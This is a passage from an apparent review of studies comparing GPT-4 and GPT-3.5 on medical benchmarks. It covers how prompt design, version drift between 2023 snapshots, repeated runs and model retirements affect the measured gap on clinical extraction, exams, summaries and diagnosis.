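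The smaller sample is unlikely to have lowered GPT-3.5's scores. Of the 200 items, 180 contained at least one entity, so there were few empty passages in which a model could list something wrong, which should have made the pilot easier. The same sampling method may well have made the relation extraction pilot easier, since both models scored much higher there than in the full study. On ChemProt, GPT-3.5 fell from 57 in the pilot to 13 in the full study and GPT-4 fell from 66 to 33, though part of that fall may come from a different way of averaging F1. The gap between the models grew from 9 points to 19 on ChemProt but shrank from 30 to 10 on drug interactions.

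The March snapshot doesn't fully explain the low score either. By April 2023, before the June snapshots existed, a different team had got an F1 of 60 from ChatGPT on the same chemical dataset. This leaves the prompt as the most likely main cause. Nobody has published a test of the old prompt on the new snapshot, or of the new prompt on the old snapshot, which would have separated the two effects.

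### Adding the prompt piece by piece

*Improving large language models for clinical named entity recognition via prompt engineering* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) provides much better evidence on prompts because it kept the snapshots fixed. It used the March 2023 snapshots of both models at temperature 0 and lengthened the prompt in steps. Several of the same researchers also worked on the 12-dataset benchmark, which adopted the idea of adding task guidance.

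The study used two datasets. MTSamples consists of 163 synthetic hospital discharge summaries, in which the models had to mark medical problems, treatments and tests. The other dataset consists of 91 reports from VAERS, the US system for reporting health problems after vaccination. In these, the models had to mark investigations, procedures and two kinds of adverse event (those that affect the nervous system and all others).

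The basic prompt described the task and the required output, which was the text with tags around each entity. The team first added material from the annotators' own guidelines, such as definitions and rules on which phrases to mark. They then added instructions based on the models' mistakes on the training data, including one not to mark consultations as tests. Finally, they added one or five annotated examples. The table gives F1 under relaxed matching, which accepts any overlap with the right phrase if the category is also right.

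| Prompt | MTSamples, GPT-3.5 | MTSamples, GPT-4 | Gap | VAERS, GPT-3.5 | VAERS, GPT-4 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 63.4 | 80.4 | 17.0 | 28.8 | 58.3 | 29.5 |
| With guidelines | 70.7 | 82.7 | 12.0 | 35.9 | 66.0 | 30.1 |
| With notes on errors as well | 71.9 | 83.8 | 11.9 | 43.1 | 68.6 | 25.5 |
| All this and one example | 77.9 | 84.9 | 7.0 | 53.1 | 69.0 | 15.9 |
| All this and five examples | 79.4 | 86.1 | 6.7 | 67.6 | 73.6 | 6.0 |

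The abstract gives slightly higher basic scores for VAERS, 30.1 and 59.3, but the gap is almost the same.

Both models improved at every step, and GPT-3.5 improved far more. On VAERS it gained 39 points, about the same as the gap between the pilot's and the full study's scores for chemicals, but here the model snapshot did not change. With the full prompt, GPT-3.5 almost matched GPT-4 with the basic prompt on MTSamples and beat it by 9 points on VAERS. A researcher who tested only one model with one of these prompts could have made either model look better.

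GPT-3.5's main problem on VAERS was missing entities. With the basic prompt, it found only 19% of them, though 63% of what it marked was correct. With the full prompt, it found 63%, and 74% of what it marked was correct. This supports the idea that part of GPT-4's lead in extraction came from matching the annotators' criteria more closely when the prompt didn't explain them.

The gap does not always narrow this much. Under exact matching, it fell from 18 points to 7 on VAERS but only from 12 to 10 on MTSamples, where adding five examples helped GPT-4 identify exact boundaries more than it helped GPT-3.5. The test sets are small, with 284 entities in MTSamples and 514 in VAERS. The team always added the parts of the prompt in the same order, so the table does not show what effect the examples would have had without the guidelines.

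A change of prompt can also have little effect. Li, Zhou and Zhang (2023), in *Benchingmaking Large Langage Models in Biomedical Triple Extraction*, had GPT-4 find pairs of entities and the relation between them in three datasets, using two prompts that asked for different output formats. F1 differed by at most 2 points, although on ChemProt GPT-4 found 37% of the right answers with one format and 28% with the other. It also gave more wrong answers with the format that found more right ones, which offset the gain in F1. The results table has no scores for GPT-3.5.

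### Licensing exams with and without a prompt

The meta-analysis by Liu seems to show the same narrowing on exam questions. In studies where researchers pasted in the questions without an introduction, GPT-3.5 averaged 54% and GPT-4 79%, a gap of 25 points. In studies where they put a prompt before the questions, the averages were 68% and 85%, a gap of 17 points. The prompt was typically an instruction for ChatGPT to answer as an experienced clinician or a medical student.

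Liu concludes that prompts significantly improved both models' performance. The evidence is weaker than this suggests, because the groups with and without prompts contain different studies. Those with prompts may have used easier exams or newer versions of the models. None of the researchers who used these simple introductions analysed their effect. The 8-point narrowing of the gap between the models is also uncertain. The published confidence intervals imply a margin of error of about 12 points, so the true change could be zero.

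One Korean study in the review compared prompts on the same exam. Its researchers explained Chinese terms used in traditional Korean medicine, translated the questions and instructions into English, and added instructions suited to the exam. They also used self-consistency, asking each question several times and taking the most common answer. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 52% to 66%. This is good evidence that prompts can matter on an exam, but the subject is specialised and there is no matching result for GPT-3.5.

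Two other studies re-asked only the questions that ChatGPT had got wrong, with prompts such as "Could you double-check the answer?" ChatGPT then corrected up to 89% of its mistakes in one study and 84% in the other. Adding these corrections to the original score would greatly exaggerate what the model can do.

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, and the researcher re-asks the other 20. If the model corrects 17 of them, its score rises to 97%. But the researcher used the answer key to decide when to ask again, which a student or doctor with a real question cannot do. Someone without the key would have to challenge all 100 answers, and the model might change some correct ones. If it changed 12 of its 80 right answers to wrong ones while correcting the same 17 mistakes, it would score 85%.

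Even guessing would raise the score. With one of five options already ruled out, a blind guess is right a quarter of the time, which adds 5 points in this example. After enough rounds, any model that never repeats a wrong answer would reach 100%. Liu excluded these retries from the pooled accuracies by using the scores from before the improved prompts.

### The same prompt or the best prompt for each

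A researcher can compare the two models fairly by giving both the same prompt or by looking for the best prompt for each. Using the same prompt is right for a hospital that already uses GPT-3.5 and wants to know what it would gain by changing only the model. Using the best prompt for each is more relevant to someone building a new system, who can adapt the prompt to whichever model they choose.

Giving both models the same prompt is easier to define and repeat, but it doesn't guarantee equal treatment. If a researcher develops the wording on one model, the other may do worse because nobody adapted the prompt to it. Both models received the same one-shot prompt on PubMedQA, but it would be odd to conclude from the result that GPT-4 was 25 points better at reading abstracts.

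"Best" is harder to define, because a better prompt may always turn up. Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, showed how much better prompting could improve GPT-4's performance. Their method, Medprompt, first finds solved training questions similar to the one being asked. It adds GPT-4's own explanations of the answers, so that the examples also show reasoning. It then gives GPT-4 the question several times, with the options in a different order each time, and combines the answers. *From Medprompt to o1* (2024), a follow-up, reports that each of the three parts improved performance on MedQA.

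In November 2023, Medprompt raised GPT-4's score on four-option MedQA by 9 points to just over 90%, making it the first model to pass 90%. GPT-5 later scored higher on the five-option version with ordinary prompts. GPT-4's 90% is of little use for a comparison with GPT-3.5 unless GPT-3.5 is prompted with similar effort. Comparing it with the 51% that GPT-3.5 scored with a simple prompt would give a gap of 39 points, 11 more than when both models received that prompt.

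The closest equivalent for GPT-3.5 predates GPT-4. Nori and colleagues' first paper cites results by Liévin, Hother and Winther (2022), who had Codex, a member of the GPT-3.5 family designed for programming, reason through each question 100 times and then combined the answers. On MedQA, Codex scored 60.2%, while GPT-4 with a simple prompt scored 75% to 79%. On MedMCQA, the scores were 59.7% and 69.5%. Prompting alone therefore did not bring Codex up to GPT-4's level on exam questions.

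On PubMedQA, Codex scored 78.2%, 3 points more than GPT-4 with a simple prompt and about the same as a human expert. The gap on this benchmark is small whenever GPT-3.5 has a prompt that suits it. Going by each model's best score in the table above, GPT-4 leads by 6.6 points in Chen and colleagues' tests and by 3.6 in Nori and colleagues', both far below the 25-point gap with the one-shot prompt.

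Better prompts can also widen a gap. On LitCovid, the set of COVID-19 papers, GPT-3.5 scored 60 and GPT-4 scored 59 when both received the same fixed example. When Chen and colleagues instead gave them the five training papers most similar to each test paper, GPT-3.5 scored 65 and GPT-4 scored 71. GPT-4 made better use of relevant examples here, so a comparison using only the fixed example would have hidden its advantage.

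Choosing the best of several prompts also tends to inflate a model's score. If five prompts are equally good and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score will be about 2.3 points too high on average. A researcher who tries five prompts on GPT-4 and only one on GPT-3.5 gives GPT-4 that advantage. The Medprompt team guarded against this by setting aside 20% of each dataset until they had finished designing the method. GPT-4 did slightly better on these questions than on the ones they had worked with, so they had not simply fitted the prompt to the test.

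Developers still have to deal with sensitivity to prompts. *irAE-GPT* (2026) describes a system that searches clinical notes for side effects of immune checkpoint inhibitors, a type of cancer drug. Its developers tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o without giving them examples. They first tried several prompts on notes from 30 patients, because earlier work, including their own, had found that small changes in wording or format could strongly affect this kind of classification. Trying every candidate prompt on every model at that stage, and reporting all the scores, would also show whether the chosen wording favours one model.

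## The same model names in March and June 2023: updates and repeated runs

A prompt that suits one release of a model may not suit the next, and in 2023 the name "GPT-4" covered more than one release. Version drift is a change in a model's behaviour under the same name. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) measured it by giving the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 the same prompts at a temperature of 0.1, which leaves little randomness in the answers.

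One of their eight tasks was a set of USMLE questions. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86.6% in March to 82.4% in June and GPT-3.5's fell by 0.8 points, so the gap shrank by 3.4 points. (A caption in the paper gives GPT-4's drop as 4.5 points, but the two accuracies differ by 4.2.) The change in the gap is small compared with the average gap of about 23 points on licensing exams. But many more answers changed than the drops in accuracy indicate.

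### How a small drop can hide many changed answers

The mismatch rate is the share of questions on which two versions of a model give different answers. Between the March and June versions, it was 12.2% for GPT-4 and 27.9% for GPT-3.5.

An answer can change in three ways. Let *a* be the percentage of questions on which GPT-4 went from right to wrong, *b* the percentage on which it went from wrong to right, and *c* the percentage on which it swapped one wrong answer for another. Then

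*a* − *b* = 4.2

*a* + *b* + *c* = 12.2

If *c* is zero, *a* is 8.2 and *b* is 4.0, their highest possible values. GPT-4 therefore lost at most about 8% of the questions and gained at most 4%. By the same calculation, GPT-3.5 lost at most about 14% and gained at most about 14%, with a net change of less than one point.

At the other extreme, *b* is zero, and GPT-4 would have corrected no wrong answers, gone from right to wrong on 4.2% of the questions, and changed from one wrong answer to another on 8%. Chen, Zaharia and Zou write that the June versions "corrected previous errors but also made additional mistakes". That is very likely true, but these percentages alone don't prove it. They published all the answers from both months, so anyone can count the three kinds of change.

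Whether the drop could be chance depends on the number of questions. If there were 300, about as many as in the text-only sample exam, McNemar's statistic for GPT-4 would be between 4.3 and 12.6, depending on *c*, which is above the 3.84 threshold for significance. GPT-3.5's loss would be two or three questions, which is well within chance. The change in the gap would have a margin of error of up to 7 points, so the gap may not have changed.

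The cause of GPT-4's drop is unclear. Its replies were much shorter in June, and in the paper's example it left out the reasoning requested in the prompt. But Nori and colleagues had found no benefit from a basic chain-of-thought prompt on the sample exam, so the shorter replies may not have lowered its score.

### A prompt that stopped working

The effect of the missing reasoning was much clearer on a test with prime numbers. The models had to say whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, and half were. The prompt asked them to think step by step and then answer yes or no. In March, GPT-4 usually tried one divisor after another and got 84.0% right. In June, it mostly replied with a single word, and its average reply fell from 638 characters to 4. Its accuracy fell to 51.1%, about what random guessing would get.

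The instruction to think step by step added 24 points to GPT-4's accuracy in March and almost nothing in June. GPT-3.5's accuracy, by contrast, rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. In March it tended to write "No" before reasoning, and sometimes its reasoning then reached the opposite conclusion, whereas in June it reasoned first. GPT-4 therefore led by 34 points in March and trailed by 25 in June, on the same numbers and with the same prompt.

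The table shows this test and two others from the paper. The models had to count the happy numbers in short intervals. A happy number is a whole number that reaches 1 when you repeatedly replace it with the sum of the squares of its digits. The coding test used 50 easy programming problems.

| Task | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June | Gap, March (points) | Gap, June (points) |
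|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime numbers | 84.0% | 51.1% | 49.6% | 76.2% | +34.4 | −25.1 |
| Happy numbers | 83.6% | 35.2% | 30.6% | 48.2% | +53.0 | −13.0 |
| Code, as the model wrote it | 52% | 10% | 22% | 2% | +30 | +8 |
| Code, with extra text removed | 52% | 70% | 46% | 48% | +6 | +22 |

### Changed behaviour or lost ability?

The first version of the paper, from July 2023, tested only prime numbers and reported that GPT-4's accuracy had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in the post *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that such results showed a change in behaviour, not a loss of ability. If every number in a test is prime, a model that always answers "prime" scores 100% and one that always answers "composite" scores zero, even if neither is able to work out whether a number is prime.

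The authors then added 500 composite numbers, which reduced the drop from 95 points to 33. The revised paper cites the post and reports that the June version of GPT-4 called almost every number composite. The paper gives the share as 99.7%, but the two figures it adds to get that total sum to 98.7%.

The coding test supports the critics more strongly. The prompt asked for code only, but the June models put formatting marks around their code, which stopped it from running. Once the researchers removed the extra text, GPT-4 solved more problems in June than in March. From March to June, GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 shrank from 30 points to 8 on the code as written but grew from 6 to 22 on the cleaned code. These gaps are imprecise because the test had only 50 problems.

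If a hospital's software passed GPT-4's output straight to another program, the system would still have broken in June. The change in behaviour matters to that hospital, but a researcher studying what GPT-4 knows needs a scoring rule that tolerates changes in format. In another test, the team asked for a yes or no answer in square brackets. GPT-4 complied 99.5% of the time in March and 0.5% in June, mainly because it had started to capitalise the first letter. A medical study that marked answers with equally strict software could mistake such a change in format for a loss of medical knowledge.

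### Five runs of a radiation biology exam

Two runs of the same snapshot can give different answers by chance, so the update may not explain every difference between the March and June answers. Chen, Zaharia and Zou checked this for GPT-3.5 on an opinion survey. The model changed 27% of its answers between March and June, while repeated runs differed on 2.8% of answers for the March snapshot and 7.0% for the June snapshot, so most of the change came from the update. They report no repeated runs for the USMLE questions.

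Bertschmann, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of large language models on the radiation and cancer biology practice exam*, asked each model the same 335 multiple-choice questions five times between August and December 2023. The questions came from a 2023 study guide for radiation oncology trainees. The researchers used the chat window, added no instructions and opened a new chat for every question.

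| Run | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.2% | 62.1% | 19.1 |
| 2 | 81.8% | 60.0% | 21.8 |
| 3 | 81.8% | 61.2% | 20.6 |
| 4 | 80.3% | 60.3% | 20.0 |
| 5 | 80.6% | 61.5% | 19.1 |

Many answers changed between runs, although the scores barely moved. From one run to the next, GPT-4 changed 30 to 37 answers (9% to 11%) and GPT-3.5 changed 71 to 81 (21% to 24%). Between the third and fourth runs, for example, GPT-4 changed 13 answers from wrong to right, 18 from right to wrong and 6 from one wrong answer to another, so its score fell by only five questions. Over all five runs, GPT-4 gave the same answer every time on 265 questions (79%) and GPT-3.5 on 203 (61%). GPT-4 gave three or more different answers to 12 questions, and GPT-3.5 did so on 53.

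The counts of changed answers are slightly unreliable. One column for GPT-3.5 totals 305 questions instead of 335, and the gains and losses do not always match the change in score. For example, GPT-3.5's score fell by seven questions from the first run to the second, but the listed changes add up to a fall of nine. Errors this small don't affect the overall pattern.

A single run was enough to estimate the gap on this exam, because the gap stayed within a 3-point range across runs. The choice of questions is a larger source of error. With 335 questions, it alone gives each model's score a margin of error of 4 or 5 points, so a researcher who wants a more precise average should usually add questions before runs. A stable average doesn't make the answer reliable for a student who asks one question once.

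### Separating updates from chance

These run-to-run changes are close to the mismatch rates of 12.2% and 27.9% on the USMLE questions, so much of the apparent drift there could be randomness. The comparison is rough because the exams differ and because Chen, Zaharia and Zou lowered the temperature to 0.1 through the API, which users of the chat window cannot do. Repeated runs should differ less at that temperature, although even a small random difference in a long written argument can lead to a different answer.

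The models may also have changed during the radiation biology runs. Bertschmann and colleagues could not select a fixed snapshot in the chat window, and they acknowledge that the models behind it may change. Liu notes that on November 6, 2023, during the months of testing, OpenAI announced later training cutoffs for both models. GPT-4's moved from September 2021 to April 2023. The team had chosen the 2023 guide because it was newer than the models' training data, and that reason is weaker for any runs after the update. But neither model's score rose over the five runs, so there is no sign that an update helped.

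A cleaner test would run each snapshot at least twice on the same questions at the same settings. If two March runs disagreed on 8% of answers, two June runs did too, and a March run disagreed with a June run on 12%, the update would have added about 4 percentage points to the disagreement rate. Since OpenAI has shut down the snapshots, researchers can now make this comparison only with answers that someone saved at the time.

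### Three attempts at radiology questions

In *Evaluation of Reliability, Repeatability, Robustness, and Confidence of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4*, Krishna and colleagues (2024) gave ChatGPT 150 radiology questions three times, waiting at least a month before the second attempt and another week before the third.

| Attempt | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 121 right (80.7%) | 104 right (69.3%) | 11.3 |
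| 2 | 117 right (78.0%) | 95 right (63.3%) | 14.7 |
| 3 | 115 right (76.7%) | 91 right (60.7%) | 16.0 |

GPT-3.5 answered 13 fewer questions correctly on the third attempt than on the first, and GPT-4 answered 6 fewer. Neither decline was statistically significant, although GPT-3.5's came close (P = .06). The gap between the models grew by almost 5 points, or seven questions, which could easily be chance. Someone who ran the test only once could have reported a gap of either 11 or 16 points.

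GPT-4 was again more consistent, giving the same answer on all three attempts for 77% of the questions, compared with 61% for GPT-3.5. Quoting a single score can hide this variation. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives GPT-4's score on board-style questions as 80.6%, which is the figure Krishna and colleagues report for the first attempt. GPT-4's average over the three attempts was 78.4%.

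On the third attempt, the team also responded to every answer by telling ChatGPT that the answer was incorrect and that it should choose a different option. GPT-4 changed its answer on 146 of the 150 questions. Only 35 of its answers had been wrong, so at least 111 of the answers it changed had been right. GPT-3.5 changed 107 answers, at least 48 of which had been right. This can happen when a user without the answer key challenges every answer. However, the team explicitly told the models to choose another option, so GPT-4 may have changed more answers because it followed that instruction more closely.

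The models' confidence ratings did little to identify wrong answers. GPT-3.5 rated its confidence at 8 or more out of 10 on every question, including the 59 it got wrong. GPT-4 did so on 141 questions, including 27 of its 35 errors. It gave a lower rating only nine times, and eight of those answers were wrong. A low rating from GPT-4 was therefore a useful warning, but most of its errors came without one. The abstract gives a P value of .89 for the difference between the models in overconfidence on wrong answers. Fisher's exact test on the published counts gives about .0002, so the abstract's value is either a mistake or refers to some other comparison.

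Some tasks produce much steadier results. In *Generative Pre-trained Transformer 4 analysis of cardiovascular magnetic resonance reports*, GPT-4 read heart scan reports from patients with suspected myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. A retest in July and August 2023 gave exactly the same results as the first evaluation. GPT-4's accuracy was 83%, so some of its consistent answers were wrong.

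### Missing dates, versions and sessions

Readers can account for updates only if a study reports its test dates and the model version. Liu assessed this with a checklist adapted from QUADAS-2, a tool for judging studies of diagnostic tests. Of the 45 licensing exam studies, Liu rated the timing as unclear in 22 and high risk in three, mostly because they gave no exact test dates.

GPT-4 scored 83% in studies with clear timing and 80% in the others, while GPT-3.5 scored 62% and 55%. Neither difference was significant (P = .12 and P = .19), and Liu concludes that test dates did not significantly affect performance. This comparison could hardly have detected drift, because it grouped studies by how clearly they reported their timing, not by which version they tested. If an update raised some scores and lowered others, the effects could cancel out within each group. The published intervals for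 GPT-3.5 are also consistent with a difference of well over 10 points.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of ChatGPT and Bard on the medical licensing examinations varies across different cultures*, state in both the abstract and the methods that they ran their tests in June 2023. That date cannot be right for all their results, because one of their four models is GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. The journal received the manuscript on June 14, 2024, and accepted it that November.

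The year may be a misprint, or the team may have tested the other models first and added GPT-4o later. The text has signs of a late addition. One passage lists how many questions each of the four models answered but gives accuracies only for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Google's Bard, and another refers to "three LLMs". If the team did add GPT-4o later, its lead over GPT-4 is based on results collected about a year apart.

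The date also matters for comparisons with other studies. GPT-4 answered 93% of the USMLE sample questions correctly in this study, compared with 84% in the zero-shot tests by Nori and colleagues. A later release of GPT-4 could explain the difference. So could the prompt, which asked for an explanation, or access to the images, although the public GPT-4 still took only text in June 2023. The gap between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 is easier to interpret if the team tested both models at about the same time. On the 326 questions without images, GPT-4 scored 94.2% and GPT-3.5 scored 68.7%, a gap of 25.5 points.

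More than half of the studies in Liu's review also don't say whether the researchers opened a new chat for each question. When Chen, Huang and colleagues told a model the right answer to a question it had got wrong, it changed its answer within that chat. In a new chat, it gave the original wrong answer again, because the correction had affected only the first chat. Hints or corrections early in a long chat can therefore influence the score on later questions.

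A paper can identify the model versions and describe how they were queried in a sentence or two. *Comparing the performance of ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo, ChatGPT-4, and Google Bard* (2024), which used Iranian medical exams, names the June 2023 snapshots of both OpenAI models and says the requests were made in late September 2023, each query in its own session. MI-CLEAR-LLM, a 2024 reporting checklist for studies of how accurate language models are in healthcare, covers the model version, the query dates, the number of attempts and the use of separate sessions.

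### Which versions researchers can still run

OpenAI has shut down these snapshots, so even a well-reported study is now hard to repeat. OpenAI says developers can in some cases arrange dedicated capacity after a shutdown, so paid access may still be possible.

The provider matters too, because Microsoft sold access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service. OpenAI shut down the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 Turbo in September 2024, while Microsoft planned to retire them on January 27, 2025. On November 13, 2024, Microsoft began moving customers who had chosen automatic updates to a later snapshot, 0125, so a researcher with that setting could have started a study on one model and finished it on another.

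Software that connects to the API can also keep displaying a model's name after the model has been retired. The automation software company Make told customers in its notice *OpenAI model deprecations on March 26, 2026* that their existing workflows might still display a retired name such as gpt-4-0314, although GPT-4.1 would process the requests. Anyone who copied the displayed name into a paper would have reported the wrong model.

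Studies of newer models have the same problem. *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination* ran each question four more times on January 21 and 22, 2026, to see how much the answers varied. It had to leave out its baseline model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, because Google had already discontinued it.

OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, but as little as two weeks for a preview. It has already shut down the May 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o and plans to shut down the two later ones on January 14, 2027. Researchers have until December 11, 2026, to repeat any medical tests that used the August 2025 snapshot of GPT-5, because OpenAI plans to shut it down that day.

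## Clinical reports, diagnoses and references: comparisons without answer options

Most of GPT-4's largest leads over GPT-3.5 come from exams that list the possible answers. Doctors rarely have such a list when they need the size of a tumour from a scan report, a diagnosis for a puzzling patient or a source for a claim, so the model has to write the answer itself. GPT-4 usually did better on these tasks too, but its lead ranged from 37 points in one count of invented references to almost nothing on one set of hospital notes.

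### Tumour measurements in CT reports

Fink, Bischoff and colleagues (2023), in *Potential of ChatGPT and GPT-4 for Data Mining of Free-Text CT Reports*, tested both models on 424 reports of follow-up CT scans, each from a different patient with lung cancer. The models had to extract lesion diameters, label metastatic disease (cancer that has spread) and decide whether the cancer had progressed. The team used 25 reports to develop the prompts. Software compared the models' output with annotations by four radiologists. The team also rated the models' explanations and recorded how often they contained made-up statements.

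| Measure | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion details extracted correctly | 98.6% | 84.0% | 14.6 |
| Whole reports extracted correctly | 96% | 67% | 29 |
| Metastatic disease, accuracy | 98.1% | 90.3% | 7.8 |
| Progression, F1 on a scale of 0 to 100 | 96 | 91 | 5 |
| Made-up statements (lower is better) | 1.7% | 13.7% | −12.0 |

The gap is twice as large for whole reports as for single details because one wrong detail makes the whole report count as wrong. If each report had three details and the errors were independent, GPT-3.5 would get 0.84³, or 59%, of reports completely right, and GPT-4 would get 0.986³, or 96%. With two details per report, the figures would be 71% and 97%. The actual results are close to these. The 29-point gap is more relevant for a cancer registry that needs complete records.

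The scores on metastatic disease may understate the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. GPT-4's published margin of error is only 0.4 points, which is too small for 424 yes-or-no answers but would be consistent with about ten labels per report, perhaps one for each part of the body. If most of those labels were "no", a model that always answered "no" would also score well.

GPT-4 had a similar lead on reports of mechanical thrombectomy, a procedure that removes a clot from an artery in the brain after a stroke. According to AuntMinnie's *Can ChatGPT ‘data mine’ patient reports for stroke registries?*, GPT-4 extracted 90.5% of the data correctly from 30 external reports and GPT-3.5 extracted 64.2%, a gap of 26 points. Of GPT-4's 169 wrong entries in the study, 150 were wrong in content and 19 in format, so better formatting would have fixed few of them. But in a test on thyroid ultrasound reports,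 described in Health Imaging's *ChatGPT both passes and fails at translating free-text into structured reports*, each model did better on some aspects of the task.

### Cancer details in hospital notes

The two models performed about equally well on one large collection of hospital notes. *Leveraging GPT-4 for identifying cancer phenotypes in electronic health records* (Bhattarai, Oh and colleagues, 2024) tested them on 13,646 notes from 63 patients with lung cancer in St. Louis. The models had to find the cancer's initial stage, the first treatment, any recurrence and the organs the recurrence affected. Two experts annotated the records to make the answer key. Both models had an F1 of 0.96 for recurrence. GPT-4 scored 0.92 for both stage and treatment and 0.68 for organs, and GPT-3.5 was close to it on most of these.

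A moderate gap could go undetected with so few patients. The team scored the results by patient, not by note, and with 63 patients an accuracy of 92% has a margin of error of about 7 points. Scoring by patient may also have made the task easier. Each patient had over 200 notes on average, so a model that missed the stage in one note could find it in another.

*Comparison of Prompt Engineering and Fine-Tuning Strategies in Large Language Models* tested both models on a related task, identifying metastatic cancer in discharge summaries that three medical fellows had labelled. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 with all six prompts, often by a large margin, and its best F1 was 0.94. GPT-3.5 tended to do better on shorter pieces of text, which may help explain why the models tied in St. Louis, where Bhattarai and colleagues split the notes into pieces of about 200 tokens.

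### Summaries of emergency visits

A model can make more kinds of mistakes when writing a summary than when filling in a field. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) took the doctor's note from each of 100 randomly chosen visits to a San Francisco emergency department. They asked the June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to turn each note into a discharge summary without adding anything. Two emergency medicine residents checked every summary against the note. They settled disagreements by discussion and consulted a senior physician when necessary.

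They counted three kinds of error. An inaccuracy contradicts the note, a hallucination adds something that isn't in it, and an omission leaves out something relevant.

| Share of summaries with | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 33% | 10% | 23 |
| At least one inaccuracy | 10% | 36% | −26 |
| At least one hallucination | 42% | 64% | −22 |
| At least one omission | 47% | 50% | −3 |

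GPT-4 was far less likely than GPT-3.5 to contradict the note, but two-thirds of its summaries still contained an error. Its summaries were much shorter, with a median of 235 words against 370, but they left out no more. The difference in omissions could easily be due to chance.

Because the hospital had removed identifying details from the notes, GPT-4 invented text to fill the gaps, which accounted for 15 of its 48 hallucinations. Others were sensible advice on follow-up care that the doctor had not written down. Without these two kinds, 47% of GPT-4's summaries would have been free of errors. Williams and colleagues give this corrected figure only for GPT-4, so it can't be compared with GPT-3.5's 10%.

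### Diagnoses from case descriptions

The largest review of free-text diagnosis does not show whether GPT-4 was more accurate than GPT-3.5. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison* (Takita, Kabata and colleagues, 2025) pooled 83 studies of diagnosis by generative AI, 73 of which asked for free-text answers. The average accuracy across all models was 52.1%. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were both significantly less accurate than expert physicians. GPT-4 was slightly more accurate than trainees and residents, but the difference was not significant. The review reports no direct test of GPT-4 against GPT-3.5, and comparing each model with doctors is a poor substitute because the studies used different cases and doctors.

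Takita and colleagues rated 63 of the 83 studies (76%) at high risk of bias, mainly because of small test sets and because nobody outside the companies knows what the models were trained on. The direct evidence is limited. Their table lists 21 studies that tested both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, and 18 of those were at high risk of bias. The 21 studies had a median of 30 cases. At accuracies near 50%, a gap measured on 30 cases has a margin of error of about 25 points if the two sets of answers are treated as separate samples. A paired test would usually be more precise, but still not precise enough to reliably measure a gap of 10 or 15 points.

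Takita and colleagues also could not adjust for some differences between the studies they reviewed. *In the search for the perfect prompt in medical AI queries* points out that most of the studies did not report their prompts in a standard way, so the reviewers could not group the results by prompt.

*A systematic review and meta-analysis of GPT-based differential diagnostic accuracy* (Nguyen, Bronson and colleagues, 2025) directly compared GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 in radiology, combining 28 studies that covered 8,852 cases. Both models received only text, mostly descriptions of images that a person had already examined. An answer was correct if it matched the published solution or the hospital radiologist's final diagnosis.

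| Correct diagnosis | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere in the model's list | 56.5% of 2,662 cases | 37.9% of 1,680 cases | 18.6 |
| First in the list | 57.1% of 1,075 cases | 51.2% of 293 cases | 5.9 |

GPT-4's lead was significant when the right diagnosis could appear anywhere in the list. For the first diagnosis in the list, the difference is significant according to the paper's text but is not marked as significant in the table. A simple test on the published counts gives a P value of about .07, so the table is probably right.

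The two rows can't describe the same set of cases. A diagnosis that comes first is also in the list, yet GPT-3.5 scored 13 points higher for naming the right diagnosis first than for listing it at all. All 28 studies reported whether the right diagnosis was in the list, but only 13 reported whether it came first, and those 13 must have used cases that were easier for GPT-3.5. The choice of cases can therefore distort the gap between the models, as it can with the pooled exam scores.

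Nguyen and colleagues reduced this problem with a regression that allows for differences between studies and for the type of input. They estimated that the odds of a correct answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) were 1.84 times as high for GPT-4 and its later variants as for GPT-3.5, with a 95% interval of 1.61 to 2.12. GPT-3.5's accuracy of 38% is equivalent to odds of 0.61. Multiplying those odds by 1.84 gives 1.12, which is an accuracy of 53% and a gap of about 15 points. That is probably a better estimate than 18.6 points, although it includes newer models such as GPT-4o.

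Heterogeneity between studies was very high (I² = 98%). Some studies let the model list three diagnoses and others five, which gives it more chances to be right. The reviewers could not confirm the number for 13 studies. Models that read text got 87% of cases right when the data were private and 48% when they were public. Contamination would instead raise scores on public cases, since a model could have seen only those in training. The public cases may be harder because journals tend to publish unusual ones.

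Neither review covers current models. Takita and colleagues searched for studies up to June 2024, and Nguyen and colleagues searched in March 2025.

### Invented references

A language model asked for sources may cite a paper that does not exist, with a plausible title, authors and journal. In *Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews*, Chelli, Descamps and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens, using 11 published reviews on the rotator cuff, the muscles and tendons around the shoulder joint. They gave each model the reviews' selection criteria and asked for matching randomised trials. They then checked every reference and counted it as invented if at least two of the title, first author and year were wrong.

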